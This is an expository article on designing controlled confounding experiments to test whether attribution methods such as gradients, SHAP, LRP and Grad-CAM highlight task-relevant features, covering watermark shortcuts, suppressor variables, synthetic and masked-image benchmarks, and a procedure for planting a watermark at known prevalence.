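# Designing controlled confounding experiments to test whether attribution methods highlight the features that carry task information

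## What the experiment tests and what counts as a correct attribution

Attribution methods score each part of an input, usually each pixel in a photograph or each word in a text, by its importance to a model's prediction. The scores for one input make up an attribution map, which most software draws as a heatmap. Engineers, doctors and auditors use these maps to check whether a model relies on a shortcut, which is a feature, such as a watermark, that correlates with the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

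A controlled confounding experiment tests whether attribution maps highlight the features that carry task information. The experimenter adds a feature to the data (the planted feature), fixes the share of each class's examples that carry it (its prevalence), trains models on the altered data, and checks whether the attributions to that feature fit its known role. Researchers disagree about what counts as a correct attribution, so a method with the same scores can pass under one definition and fail under another.

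In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) ran boat pictures through two image classifiers and drew attribution maps for the class "boat". The high scores followed the outline of the boat for a deep neural network, but lay over the water at the bottom of the picture for an older kind of classifier. Both models recognised boats fairly well, so their test results barely showed this difference. On a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, the network's map still had positive scores along the hull, while the older model classified the picture as "aeroplane".

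### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output (say, its score for "boat") changes with a small change in each pixel alone. In a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector, so it is the same for every input. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value gives "gradient times input", which is closer to a measure of the pixel's contribution to the output than of the output's sensitivity to the pixel.

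Integrated Gradients needs a baseline input, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between that pixel's values in the real image and the baseline. For a linear model, a pixel's attribution is its weight times that difference.

SHAP scores features using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds features one at a time, and a feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, over all possible orders. The usual version fills in the features not yet added with values drawn from the data, as if all features were independent.

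Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network from the output. It divides the relevance R_j of each neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij, so that R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

Grad-CAM uses the grids of activations in a late layer of a convolutional network. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the result to the size of the image, which is why its maps are coarse and blurry.

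### The watermark on the horse photographs

The best-known case of a shortcut found with an attribution map comes from the same 2019 paper. Lapuschkin and colleagues used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in twenty object classes. Their older classifier, a Fisher vector model, condenses small image patches into statistics and passes these to a separate linear classifier for each class. Over all classes, its average precision, a common accuracy measure for detectors, was 12 points lower than the deep network's. On horses the two scores were close, at 80 percent for the Fisher vector model and 82 for the network.

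In LRP maps of the same horse photograph, the deep network's high scores lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's lay in the lower left corner. That corner contained a copyright tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures but had gone unnoticed for years. When the researchers cut out the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer classified the image as a horse, while the deep network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified that picture as a horse. A model that relies on such a cue is called a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was in fact watching its master's reactions.

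The case is convincing because the editing establishes reliance, the dependence of a model's predictions on a feature, without any attribution method. The researchers used LRP to find features to test, and this worked more than once. When they clustered the network's LRP maps for aeroplanes, they found a group with high scores on the artificial padding at the image border, and changing the padding changed the network's output.

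Other papers drew larger conclusions. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) holds that in the extreme case a single test image is enough to expose the misbehaviour. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a similar trial with a different deep network, VGG16, and takes the high relevance of the watermark as confirmation that the network relies on it. The 2019 case does not support inferring a model's behaviour from its map in this way. The tag had almost no effect on the deep network there, so a bright watermark in another network's map is worth checking by editing the picture.

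To know whether the inference is safe, we would need to know how often LRP highlights something the model ignores and how often it misses something the model relies on. A few discoveries are not enough to estimate those rates. The copyright tag got high scores only in the classifier that relied on it, but the two classifiers also differed in architecture, and the researchers used different LRP rules for each, so the maps could differ for at least three reasons. A method that simply highlighted edges would also have highlighted the tag, because its lettering has sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this concern with planted watermarks in *Feature salience* and largely confirmed it.

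More photographs of the same kind would not help, because natural data don't come with a list of the features that should score high. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) observe in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that studies on real data therefore rely on substitutes for such a list. One is human judgement, but an expert may reject a correct map because the model has found a pattern unknown to experts, or accept a wrong one because it looks familiar. The other is to delete the highlighted features and check whether performance drops. This test is also flawed, as a small example will show.

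### Confounded features and suppressors

A feature is informative if it is by itself statistically associated with the label. This means that the joint distribution p(x, y) differs from the product p(x)p(y), so knowing the feature alone changes the odds on the label. The copyright tag was informative, but it was also confounded, which means that the association existed only because a third factor influenced both the feature and the label. That factor was presumably the source of the pictures, since the benchmark's images came from the photo site Flickr, where the horse pictures often had a copyright mark. Every confounded feature is informative as long as the third factor is present, but the association disappears when the data come from another source.

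A suppressor is a feature unrelated to the label that a model can use to subtract noise from an informative feature. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A model given the patient's age can adjust the blood pressure reading for it and diagnose the disease more accurately, although age alone does not predict who is ill. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) suggests that parts of an image's background can also be suppressors, because they reveal the lighting and so allow a model to correct the brightness of the object.

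The two causal diagrams, with arrows from cause to effect, are short:

- confounded feature X: X ← C → Y
- suppressor X₂: Y → X₁ ← X₂

In the upper diagram, C is the third factor and Y the label. In the lower one, the label and the suppressor both leave their mark on X₁, which statisticians call a collider, and no path of influence connects X₂ with Y. (Some authors draw confounding differently. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, let the input feature itself be the confounder, with arrows to the label and to another feature. The version with C suits watermarks better, since a watermark does not turn anything into a horse.)

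A planted watermark is a slightly unusual confounded feature because the label influences the picture through the experimenter's rule for when to add the mark. As with the horse tag, the association lasts only as long as the rule does, which is what matters for a shortcut. A planted watermark can also be a suppressor. If it is equally common in both classes and partly covers the animal, a model can improve its predictions by learning what the watermark looks like and discounting it.

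### A worked example with two variables

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be noise that has nothing to do with y. The model receives two numbers:

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting gives x₁ − x₂ = y, so a linear model with weights 1 and −1 is right 100 percent of the time. Suppose that d follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A model with x₁ alone then gets about 63 percent of cases right, and a model with x₂ alone gets 50 percent, which is chance. Knowing x₁ makes x₂ informative. For example, if x₁ is 4, then x₂ = 3 means that y is +1, and x₂ = 5 means that y is −1.

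If y = 1 and d = 3, then x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The gradient is (1, −1), so gradient times input gives 4 and −3, which add up to the output, 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same two numbers. The usual form of SHAP does too, because both inputs average zero. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows that the basic form of LRP equals weight times input on a linear model, so it also gives 4 and −3. Grad-CAM does not apply here because the model has no convolutional layer.

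The suppressor's share of the total absolute attribution, given in the last column, varies erratically across a few other inputs.

| y | d | x₁ | x₂ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 43% |
| +1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 60% |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 60% |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In two of these four cases, the uninformative feature x₂ gets the larger score. Keeping only the top-ranked feature would not fix the problem, because in those cases it would discard x₁.

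A classifier can still put weight on the suppressor when the noise does not cancel perfectly. Wilming and colleagues showed this in 2023 by solving a more general version of the example, in which both features carry normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, so any non-zero correlation puts weight on the suppressor. With their illustrative values of c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the informative feature. Among the many methods they analyzed on this problem, gradients, LRP, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) all gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

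A few methods gave x₂ a score of exactly zero, and all of them use the data as well as the model. The Pattern method, for instance, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the two-variable example, the output equals y, and d has no covariance with y, so x₂ scores 0 and x₁ scores 1.

### Three standards of correctness

Whether the −3 for x₂ is a mistake depends on which features count as "important". *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of features that the word can refer to. Both x₁ and x₂ influence the model, but only x₁ has a statistical relation to the target. A third way of judging the score uses neither set and compares models with each other.

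#### Informativeness

Under the informativeness standard, a feature may score high only if it and the label are statistically dependent. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property. By this standard, x₂ is a false positive, and every method that returns 4 and −3 fails.

The best argument for this standard is that people already read attribution maps this way. A clinician who learns that a diagnosis "was based on" the patient's sex will conclude that sex has something to do with the disease, when the model may only be correcting a measurement whose normal level differs between men and women. Similarly, a regulator who finds a high score on a protected attribute in a hiring model can't tell from the score whether the model is exploiting the attribute or removing its influence, and the two call for opposite remedies. The standard is also convenient for experimenters,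 who can tell which features are informative from how they built the data, before training a model.

This property has two weaknesses. First, it only rules out highlighting uninformative features, so a method can satisfy it while missing some informative features or giving a high score to one that the model ignores. For example, a bright copyright tag in the deep network's map would have satisfied it. Second, it has trouble with features that are informative only in combination. In one *XAI-TRIS* task, each image contains two block shapes, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. Each shape is light in half the images of either class, so neither predicts the class alone. Clark and colleagues sensibly count both as important, under a wording that also admits features associated with the target "by construction". But a suppressor is also informative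 only in combination. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that scoring features one at a time is insufficient and that a joint measure needs knowledge of the causal structure. The label determines the shapes in the block task but has no causal path to x₂ in the suppressor example, a difference that correlations between single features and the label cannot reveal.

#### Faithfulness

Under the faithfulness standard, a high score is correct if the model's output depends on the feature. Raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by 1, so a high score for x₂ is correct. A method that gave x₂ a score of zero would miss one of the two features the model uses.

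This will persuade someone who has to keep the model running. If the sensor behind x₂ fails and sends zeros, accuracy falls from 100 percent to 63. If it sends readings that belong to other cases, accuracy falls to about 59, which is worse than having no second sensor. An engineer wants to know that in advance, whether or not x₂ is informative by itself. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends using each kind of attribution for a different purpose and concludes, from two applications with real data, that neither kind is right in general.

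This dependence appears only when someone changes one input and holds the other fixed. If the noise d itself rises by 1, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the output does not change. Haufe and colleagues make this point with a version of the example that has one sign reversed, and use it to question whether such a model "uses" the feature at all. Changing one input alone also produces inputs unlike any in the data. In real cases x₁ and x₂ always differ by exactly 1, so the pair (4, 0), which results from deleting x₂, never occurs.

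Users of Shapley values have argued over this for years, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lays out the positions. The interventional version measures how the prediction would change if a feature were forced to its baseline value, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend it for nearly all purposes. The conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes once the feature is observed, and Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer it for risk management because it avoids impossible inputs. However, the conditional version does not settle the matter of suppressors. For y = 1 and d = 3, it gives roughly 0.71 to x₁ and 0.29 to x₂, which is less lopsided than 4 and −3, but the attribution to x₂ is still not zero.

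Deleting x₂ lowers accuracy, so a method that highlights x₂ passes the deletion test. The test is a fair check of faithfulness, but passing it is not evidence that x₂ carries information about the label. Haufe and colleagues object that researchers widely treat the test as a stand-in for correctness in general.

#### Comparison between models

The comparison standard requires only that a feature score higher in a model where it matters more than in one where it matters less. Yang and Kim compared importance maps across models in this way in 2019. Researchers using this standard don't have to specify the right score for a single map. If two models share an architecture and differ only in their training data, and the researcher applies the same method to the same image, the image's edges and contrasts should contribute about the same amount to both maps, and the difference between the maps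 should reflect the training.

For x₂, whether a method passes depends on which second model is used for comparison. If the second model is trained on data in which x₂ is noise unrelated to x₁, its best weight on x₂ is zero. The score should therefore fall from −3 to 0, and gradient times input passes. If the second model is instead trained on data in which x₂ equals −y plus noise and x₁ equals y plus separate noise of the same size, x₂ is informative, but the best weights are again in the ratio 1 to −1. When the two models are scaled alike, they are the same function. Any method that uses only the function and the input must then return identical scores for x₂, although it is a suppressor in one case and carries information about the label in the other. These scores meet the comparison standard because both models depend on x₂ equally, but a user could not use them to determine which model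 had learned something about the label from x₂.

A watermark experiment creates this situation on purpose. When the watermark is more common in one class and the model relies on it, all three standards allow it a high score. If it is equally common in both classes and the model has learned to discount it, the informativeness standard counts a high score as an error, but the faithfulness standard does not. Neither standard alone is enough to detect shortcuts, because a shortcut is a feature that is informative in the training data and that the model relies on. The experimenter therefore has to control how informative the watermark is and verify that the model relies on it.

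In the basic experiment, researchers take labeled photographs, for example of cats and dogs, and make three training sets from them: a confounded set in which a watermark is more common on the dogs, a balanced set in which it is equally common on both, and a clean set with no watermark. They train models of the same design on each set, then determine which models rely on the watermark using only the models' predictions. Next, they compute attribution maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark and measure how much of the attribution falls inside the watermark region. If the informativeness standard applies, the method passes when the watermark scores clearly higher in the models that learned it as a shortcut, and fails when it scores about as high in all of them.

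## How much of the data to control

The basic experiment controls the watermark on each photograph and leaves the cats and dogs as they are. Some researchers control more, by generating every pixel or by drawing artificial signals on real backgrounds. Others control less, leaving real images untouched and asking people to mark the parts that matter. With more control, the experimenter knows more about which features are informative, but the task is less like those people use attribution maps for.

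### Fully generated data

When a program produces both the image and its label, the experimenter can list the informative features before training any model. The two-variable example was of this kind, and Clark and colleagues did the same with images in *XAI-TRIS*. Their images measure 64 by 64 pixels and contain one or both of two block shapes, a T and an L, on a background. There are four classification problems, one linear and three non-linear:

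- Linear: one class has the T near the top left, the other has the L near the bottom right.
- Multiplicative: the shapes and places are the same, but the shape scales the background's values instead of adding to them.
- Translation and rotation: the T or the L appears anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- Exclusive-or: this is the task described earlier, in which the class depends on whether the two shapes match.

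Except in the multiplicative problem, each image x is a weighted sum of the shape s and the background n:

x = α·s + (1 − α)·n

A larger α makes the shape stand out more. The background is white noise, in which every pixel varies independently; smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values; or a greyscale photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

Smoothing the noise creates suppressors. A pixel just outside the T has nothing to do with the label, but its noise is almost the same as the noise on the T, so a model can subtract it, like x₂ in the two-variable example. On the linear problem, a linear model was right about 90 percent of the time on white noise with α = 0.03, and 100 percent of the time on smoothed noise with α = 0.02. It did better even though the shape was fainter, which would fit with it using the surrounding pixels to cancel the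 noise.

Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each of the twelve combinations of problem and background, trained up to three kinds of model on them, and applied sixteen attribution methods. In most cases, the methods located the shapes less well on smoothed noise than on white noise, which the researchers put down to the suppressors. But they chose α separately for each background, and in three of the four problems the shapes were fainter on smoothed noise, which may explain part of the difference. They also compared the methods with a Laplace filter, an edge detector that marks sudden changes in brightness and has no access to the model. Differences in faintness don't affect this comparison, because the filter and the methods were applied to the same images. On smoothed noise, the filter located the shapes better than nearly all the attribution methods in both the rotation and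 the exclusive-or problem.

Even with full control of the data, the experimenter does not know which of the informative features a model uses. In the linear problem, the absence of the T from the top left is as informative as the presence of the L at the bottom right, so a model that looks at only one corner may be as accurate as one that looks at both. A method that correctly highlighted that corner would then appear to have missed half of the informative pixels. Clark and colleagues acknowledged this problem and chose scores that penalise missed pixels less than wrongly highlighted ones. Other researchers build the model by hand so that they also know how it works.

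Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured reliance instead. They rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, 500 of them for testing. Every bird has the same body, to which the program attaches one of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 6 kinds of wings, 4 kinds of feet and 9 tails. This gives 2,592 possible birds, and the researchers chose 50 at random as the species. They also varied the viewpoint and lighting, and scattered objects in the background. A human expert identified 97.4 percent of the test birds correctly.

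Many of the parts are redundant. In a random draw of this kind, about 40 percent of the species should have a unique combination of tail and wings. A model could identify those birds perfectly from tail and wings alone, even though the beak is also informative, so the experimenter has to test which parts the model relies on. Hesse and colleagues re-rendered each test bird with one part missing, recorded how far the model's score for the correct species fell, and checked whether the parts whose removal lowered the score most also had the highest attributions.

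Deleting x₂ in the two-variable example produced pairs of values that never occur in the data, and removing a bird's beak could likewise produce an image unlike any in the data. The researchers therefore added incomplete birds to the training set, each labeled with every species it could still belong to. This is the most careful deletion test that a fully generated dataset allows, but it still removes parts one at a time. If a model can identify a bird from either its tail or its wings, removing only one may change the model's output very little, and both will look unimportant.

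Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of attribution methods and networks. The methods tended to find the important areas, but all of them were poor at ranking those areas. The methods' relative performance also changed from one network to another.

*XAI-TRIS* applies the informativeness standard, while the deletion test in *FunnyBirds* applies the faithfulness standard. A method could therefore do well on one and badly on the other without contradiction.

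### Generated signals on realistic backgrounds

A doctor who wants to use attribution maps on brain scans will learn little from tests on cartoon birds. *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses semi-synthetic data, which means real examples altered by a known procedure. The researchers drew artificial lesions on real magnetic resonance images from about a thousand healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The lesions imitate white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that doctors associate with ageing and dementia.

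To make the lesions, the researchers blurred random noise, turned it into black and white blobs, and sorted the blobs by compactness. Compactness is a blob's area A divided by the area of a circle with the same perimeter p, which equals 4πA/p². A circle scores 1 and a square about 0.79. Blobs that scored above 0.8 became "regular" lesions, and those below 0.4 became "irregular" ones. Each image received three to five lesions of one kind at random places in the brain, and the network had to classify them as regular or irregular.

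This design lets experimenters use brain scans without listing everything in them, which would be impossible. The label depends only on the shape of the lesions, which is unrelated to the person scanned, so the brain tissue does not predict the label. At most, the tissue can act as a suppressor, by helping the network subtract the background from the lesions. The ImageNet backgrounds in *XAI-TRIS* work the same way.

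In exchange, the researchers gave up the more natural task of telling healthy brains from brains with lesions. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) explain in the study's preprint that it is hard to say which pixels a correct map should highlight in a healthy brain. They concede that the distinction they used instead, between regular and irregular lesions, has no immediate physiological basis.

The correct answer is also not entirely obvious. Lesions of both kinds are bright, so a pixel in the middle of a lesion looks much the same in either class, and the information lies in the outline. Oliveira and colleagues count every lesion pixel as correct, which is sensible, but another experimenter might count only the edges. Clark and colleagues mention the same ambiguity for the block shapes in *XAI-TRIS*.

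The study used two versions of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, one first trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to tell male from female brains. The researchers then retrained each version on the lesion task to five degrees, ranging from only the earliest layers to the whole network. They did 15 training runs per degree and kept the most accurate models. To score a map, they counted the pixels in the lesions, took the same number of top-scoring pixels from the map, and calculated what share of these lay inside a lesion.

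On the 2,371 test images that all the models classified correctly, the quality of the attribution maps varied widely between methods. It also ranged from very good to very poor between images for a single method, even when the model was accurate. When Oliveira and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, every method produced better maps for networks pretrained on brain scans than for those pretrained on photographs. The score therefore depends on both the attribution method and the network's training history.

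*EXACT* (2024) later included the dataset in a platform for comparing attribution methods, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) used it with images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels.

### Real images with a planted feature

A watermark on a photograph of a dog is also an artificial signal on a real background, but here the label comes from the photograph. The experimenter knows where the watermark is, how common it is in each class and what the same picture looks like without it, but not what else in the picture predicts "dog".

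This is enough to compare the watermark's scores between a model that learned it as a shortcut and one that did not, but not to grade a whole map. If a map highlights the grass behind the dog, this may be an error, or it may be correct because the dogs in this dataset are often outdoors. There is also no single right value for the watermark's share of the attribution, because that depends on how much the model relies on the animal.

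To grade the whole map, the experimenter would need a complete list of the informative features, meaning every property of the picture whose distribution differs between the classes. With real labels, nobody can finish such a list. Dogs and cats differ in the texture of their fur, but people also photograph them in different places, from different distances and perhaps with different cameras. Each camera and each compression program leaves its own noise in the picture. Researchers can test any feature they think of, but they will not think of every pattern of noise. Even a complete list of single properties would miss informative combinations, such as the two shapes in the exclusive-or problem. Clark and colleagues gave the lack of such a list as their first reason for controlling only selected features in their 2026 experiments.

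### Masked images

An obvious response is to cover up everything that is known to be informative, train a new model on what remains, and see whether it can still predict the label. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, did this with images of melanomas and harmless skin lesions. They began by blacking out the lesion. Its silhouette was still visible, and doctors use the regularity of the border for diagnosis, so they covered it with a black rectangle. The size of the rectangle still revealed the size of the lesion, so they enlarged it to at least 250 by 250 pixels in images of 299 by 299, which is about 70 percent of the picture. (Rectangles that were already larger stayed as they were, so the very largest lesions may still have left a trace.)

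Bissoto and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. With no visible information about the lesion, their network's AUC still exceeded 0.67, which dermatologists had reached on a separate set of complete images. This was well above chance, so something in the remaining skin or in the way the pictures were taken must have predicted the diagnosis. Because the two sets of images differed, the result does not show that the network was better than the dermatologists.

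Five years later, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, used the same idea on 93,203 chest X-rays. They trained separate networks on full images, images without the lungs, and images with only the lungs. They made each mask both as an exact outline and as a rectangle, because an outline shows the shape of the lungs even when the inside is black. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia when a rectangle covered the lungs. The networks trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs.

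A mask may leave real signs of disease visible, so such results do not always point to a shortcut. For example, an enlarged heart is still visible when only the lungs are covered. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to diagnose some of the same images. He found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in the images without lungs, and one of these was an enlarged heart. The researchers also used a simple model to predict disease from only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. It reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks must have found something more. SHAP maps highlighted areas at the edges of the masked images, but the researchers saw no reason for a model to use them.

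If a model beats chance on masked images, the images must still contain information about the label, although the mask itself can supply it, for example through its size. Failure to beat chance does not rule out such information, because the network may have been unsuitable or had too few training images. Any one model's accuracy is only a lower limit on what a better model could achieve from the same pixels.

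The second dataset in *Mask of truth* shows how a reassuring result can mislead. It contains 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, taken with three cameras and used to detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose this disease from the optic disc, mainly by comparing the size of the disc with that of the hollow in its centre. As expected, the AUC was higher when the networks were given only the disc (0.78) than when they were given everything except the disc (0.58). With a rectangle over the disc, the AUC was 0.44, which is below chance and suggests that estimates from so few images are imprecise.

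The researchers then enlarged the masks in the images of one class only, which changed the apparent size of the disc. The AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. Disc size by itself is not a sign of glaucoma, so this network had learned a shortcut that covering the disc could not have revealed, because the shortcut lay inside the region that the test treats as legitimate.

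Better masks can solve part of the problem. *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* describes filling in the brain lesions instead of covering them with black patches, then retraining the network on the altered scans. Filling in the lesions avoids leaving the outline of a mask, but it doesn't remove information that nobody thought to mask.

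Label reassignment uses random labels to remove that information, whether or not the experimenter has listed it. This works because a random label is independent of everything in the picture. But once the labels are fully random, a picture labeled "dog" is as likely to show a cat, and the model no longer learns the task the photographs were collected for. An experimenter who keeps the real labels can't know all the informative features.

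### Real images with human annotations

Researchers can leave both the images and the task unchanged and ask people to mark the important regions, such as the outline of an animal or tumour. They then know where people see the object, but have no control over the link between features and label.

If annotators had outlined the horses in the horse photographs, the Fisher vector model's map would have counted as wrong for highlighting the copyright tag. But the model did rely on the tag, and the map was useful because it revealed this.

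Oliveira and colleagues also deliberately avoided annotations by medical experts, despite the experts' specialist knowledge. Experts may base their judgement on a confounded feature, a suppressor, or a correlation that arose by chance in earlier small studies. Medical doctrine also changes. Researchers are currently questioning the causal role of beta-amyloid and tau deposits in dementia, so an annotation based on today's theory may later prove wrong. Still, Oliveira and colleagues regard experiments with annotated data as a valuable addition to experiments with a known answer, though not a replacement for them.

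A model may use the annotated region for the wrong reason even when its attribution map matches the annotation perfectly. SHAP maps for the glaucoma networks highlighted the optic disc, as an ophthalmologist would. But the networks may have been using the size of the disc, and a map of pixels cannot show whether they used that or the comparison that doctors make.

Annotations are still useful for checking whether the highlighted regions are the ones a hospital's radiologists look at, which matters if the maps are supposed to direct a doctor's attention. But if a map highlights a region outside the annotation, the hospital can't determine from the annotation whether that region is an error of the attribution method, an error of the model or a discovery.

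### Whether results on simple data carry over

Few people want to classify block shapes or invented birds, so the value of these benchmarks depends on whether their results carry over to real images. People often argue that a method that fails an easy test will also fail harder ones. Hesse and colleagues similarly argue that their dataset is useful as long as methods have trouble explaining even the models trained on it.

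The argument works only if the cause of the failure is also present in the harder case. This is plausible for suppressors, because neighbouring pixels are correlated in photographs as well as in smoothed noise, so suppressors can help a model in both cases. Other failures are less clear. Grad-CAM and RISE (a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes) often missed important parts of the birds, and Hesse and colleagues suspect that this may be because the parts are small and these methods produce coarse maps. Coarse maps might do no harm on an X-ray of an enlarged heart, because the heart is large.

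It is also hard to tell which of two tests is harder. In *XAI-TRIS*, the maps for the convolutional network were good on photographs, which look more complicated than smoothed noise. But α was also between 1.6 and 7.5 times as large on photographs as on smoothed noise, which made the shapes easier to see. A realistic background does not make a test harder if the experimenter also makes the signal stronger.

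A failure on simple data is enough to refute a general claim, such as the claim that a method highlights only informative features, but not to predict that the method will fail in a particular hospital. Clark and colleagues mention the risk that someone might reject a useful method because the benchmark is stricter than real use, although they consider this far-fetched.

A pass is much weaker evidence. The Laplace filter did better than nearly all attribution methods on two of the *XAI-TRIS* problems because the correct answer happened to have clear edges, not because the filter can reveal what a model has learned. Artificial lesions raise the same suspicion, since they are brighter than the tissue around them. Clark and colleagues (2026) warn that visually salient lesions may inflate the scores of attribution methods, and call for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the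 background.

An attribution method that passes the test on one network may fail it on another trained for the same task. In *FunnyBirds*, the ranking of the methods depended on the network, and in the lesion study, the quality of the maps depended on what the network had learned beforehand. The method that ranks first on a benchmark may therefore not rank first on a different model.

Hesse and colleagues are more optimistic. They acknowledge that their dataset does not fully represent natural images, but conclude that their findings appear to translate well to real data. When they made the birds more realistic, with textured parts and real photographs as backgrounds, the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They also tested ProtoPNet, a network that explains its predictions by pointing to similar patches in training images. Only 510 of 1,000 patches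 touched the same body part as the patch they were supposed to resemble. An earlier study with human participants had reached a similar conclusion about the method.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The more realistic birds still consisted of the same five parts. The agreement about ProtoPNet concerns a failure, the kind of result most likely to carry over. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their tests alongside benchmarks on natural images.

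The choice of data therefore depends on the question.

| Research question | Suitable data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method give high scores to suppressors? | Fully generated data | How often this matters in real images |
| Does the method rank features by the model's reliance on them? | Fully generated data with removable parts | Whether the ranking is right when parts interact |
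| Does the method find a known signal among realistic structures? | Generated signals on realistic backgrounds | Whether it would find a less salient signal, or one in a natural task |
| Does a feature score higher when a model has learned it as a shortcut? | Real images with a planted feature | Whether the rest of the map is correct |
| Do the known features account for all the information about the label? | Real images with those features masked | Whether a better model would find more |
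| Does the method highlight what experts look at? | Real images with human annotations | Whether the model uses those regions as experts do |

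## Planting a feature at a known prevalence

An experimenter using real photographs and real labels controls only the planted feature and must add it without changing anything else. The procedure below plants a watermark in a dataset with equal numbers of dog and cat photographs. Let a be the prevalence of the watermark among the dog photographs and b its prevalence among the cat photographs.

### The construction

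1. Split the original photographs into training, validation and test sets, each with as many dogs as cats.
2. Bring all photographs to their final size and range of pixel values.
3. Fix a and b, for example at 80 and 20 percent.
4. Within each split, draw at random which dogs and which cats will get the watermark.
5. Add the watermark to those photographs, then save all photographs, altered or not, in the same lossless format.
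6. Store a mask that records which pixels belong to the watermark.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with equal prevalences for the balanced set, and keep a copy of every photograph without the watermark for the clean set.
8. Save each test photograph as a pair, once with the watermark and once without.

The experimenter splits the photographs into training and test sets before making several versions of each. If the versions were made first and then shuffled, the same dog could appear without the watermark in the training set and with it in the test set, and the model might remember the picture. In their cat-and-dog experiment, Clark and colleagues used one split for all three versions of the data, so no picture in any training set appeared in any test set.

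The order of steps 2 and 5 also matters. Clark and colleagues rescaled each picture's pixel values to run from 0 to 1 before adding the watermark. If they had rescaled afterwards, a watermark brighter than anything else in the picture would have darkened the rest of the picture, and every pixel would have carried information about the watermark.

In step 4, drawing an exact number of photographs is better than tossing a coin for each. With 100 dogs, 100 cats and a fair coin, the two prevalences in the "balanced" set would differ by 5 to 6 percentage points on average, so the watermark would be slightly informative about the class. The draw must also be random within each class. If the files are sorted by photographer and the experimenter takes the first 80 percent of the dog files, the watermark will correlate with other traits of those photographers' pictures.

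For the mask, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, use the set of pixels that the alteration actually changes. If x is the original picture and x̂ the altered one, the mask is

φ(x) = {i : x̂ᵢ ≠ xᵢ}

By this definition, the mask excludes a white letter on a white wall, so the mask varies slightly between pictures. An experimenter who wants the same region in every picture can store the watermark's outline instead.

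When the classes get different alterations, Zhou and colleagues combine the masks. Suppose the dog pictures get a watermark at the top edge and the cat pictures get one at the bottom edge. A model can recognise a cat from the empty top edge, so a high attribution score there is correct even though the cat pictures were altered only at the bottom. For the same reason, pictures without a watermark need a mask over the place where the watermark would have been.

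With 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, the three training sets look like this:

| Training set | Dogs with watermark | Dogs without | Cats with watermark | Cats without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded (80/20) | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Balanced (50/50) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Clean | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

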